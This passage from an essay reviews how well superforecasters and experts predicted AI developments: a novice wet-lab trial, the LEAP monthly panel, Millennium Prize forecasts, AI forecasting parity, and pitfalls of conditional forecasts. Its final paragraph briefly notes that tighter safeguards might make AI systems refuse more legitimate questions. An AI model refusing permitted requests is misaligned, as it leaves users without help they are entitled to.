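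In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe an error in the other direction. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from summer 2025. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

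| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But if the true success rate with language models had been 27%, a result as low as 5.2% would have been extremely unlikely.

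The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the laboratory work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But with only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Accuracy again had little connection with views on risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all participants.

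Across these studies and the Metaculus contest, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass difficult tests and overestimated some of its effects outside them. The trial used models well over a year old, so it is weak evidence about what today's systems can help a novice do. But it does show that a surprising benchmark result doesn't necessarily mean the practical danger has grown by as much.

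### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts from the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part.

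LEAP avoids several weaknesses of ordinary surveys. Participants are told beforehand how the institute will decide each question, and many questions carry rewards for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The questions' deadlines also vary widely, which will eventually let the institute compare accuracy on near and distant events.

The panel's membership still differs somewhat from the group that was invited. People with ties to effective altruism, defined broadly to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, were 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI companies were 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed.

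In the eighth survey, from April to May 2026, participants repeated a forecast from the first survey of how much AI would affect society by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

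Revising a forecast is sensible when new evidence arrives, but the direction of future revisions should be unpredictable. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance today and expects to give it 50% on average next year should say 50% now. One upward revision is no cause for concern, but a long series of revisions in the same direction would suggest that the panel reacts too slowly and that its next revision will probably go the same way.

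The Forecasting Research Institute describes one forecast from the eighth survey that was almost out of date before the survey closed. Participants predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

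The ninth survey, from May to June 2026, covered risks. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%, so superforecasters are not always less worried than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' median forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

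| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the 272-expert Delphi. LEAP's experts said that if an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives a chance of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave dangerous AI capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even though its threshold for deaths was a million. The Delphi definition also covered intangible harms and perhaps losses that build up over several events, which may explain part of the gap. If the definitions don't explain the rest, a policymaker could get a very different picture of the risk by consulting one panel rather than the other.

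By early December 2026, the institute did not appear to have published accuracy scores for the whole panel. For now, the case for trusting LEAP rests on how carefully the institute designed it and on a few early results.

### A mathematical forecast and its fine print

In August and September 2025, LEAP's participants forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

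Events moved much faster than forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The community behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

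The official question is still open, though. It resolves as "yes" only if the Clay institute credibly reports a solution by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. If people and AI worked together, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, points out that the Clay institute's rules are a further obstacle. The institute recognises a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A proof published in early 2027 therefore couldn't qualify before early 2029. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only one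 of the institute's prize problems solved before LEAP's survey, the wait was seven years. The institute could perhaps report a solution before it formally awards a prize, but it is unclear from the question's wording whether that would count.

Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of these rules, but 40% for 2030. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", the median expert's 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though AI produced two solutions more than a year before the deadline. If the 2030 question resolves as "yes", the median expert's 20% will get a poor score of 0.64, and Mayland's 40% will get 0.36.

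We therefore can't judge from the median forecast how surprised the experts should be. Some gave low figures because they had read the Clay institute's rules. Others doubted the technology, including one who wrote that AI seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Many of those with high forecasts had relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Participants with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed such statements. A rival company solved one first, but the optimists were roughly right about the timing.

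The exact wording also mattered for a question in the ninth survey. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Policy papers that cite such forecasts should quote the conditions as well as the percentage.

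### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now compete with the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The comparison relied on extrapolation, because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a separate contest that summer, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant.

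This makes good short-term forecasts much cheaper, so officials could check dozens of a ranking's factual assumptions for less than the cost of one expert panel. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional questions, such as conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Policymakers need this kind of forecast most, but it is hard to score.

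### What a tournament cannot score

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledges that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Extinction forecasts also can't be scored if extinction happens, since nobody will be left to score them, and if it doesn't happen, whoever gave the lowest probability gets the best score, even if humanity was just lucky.

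Forecasts of very rare events are hard to check even when people survive the events. In the biosecurity study, the median expert estimated the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate was 1.25% without new safeguards, and 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Even at 1.25% a year, there would be a 28% chance of no such epidemic in a century, so checking these estimates against outcomes would take a very long time.

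Forecasts also rarely show what a policy would achieve. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason decision-makers have made little use of them, and recommend asking forecasters how their forecasts would change under different policies. These conditional forecasts are an improvement, but they can mislead even when they are perfectly calibrated.

Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe. If it is dangerous, the chance of a serious accident is 20% without mandatory audits and 15% with them. If it is fairly safe, the figures are 4% and 2%. Audits reduce the risk either way. But governments are more likely to require audits when they see danger, so suppose they do so in 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones. Then:

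- chance of an accident if governments require audits: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 2% = 12.4%
- chance of an accident if they don't: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%

A well-calibrated forecaster would give these figures, and a careless reader would conclude from them that audits cause accidents. To avoid this, forecasters would have to estimate what would happen if a government required audits regardless of the danger. Checking that estimate, like checking a ranking of policies, would require a trial that assigns the policy at random.

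Finally, no outcome can show whether a policy's benefits justified its drawbacks. If the experts are right that the safeguards would cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year on average, since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. But biologists might wait longer for DNA, and AI systems might refuse more of their users' legitimate questions. Accurate forecasters have no more authority than other experts to weigh those delays and refusals against lives.
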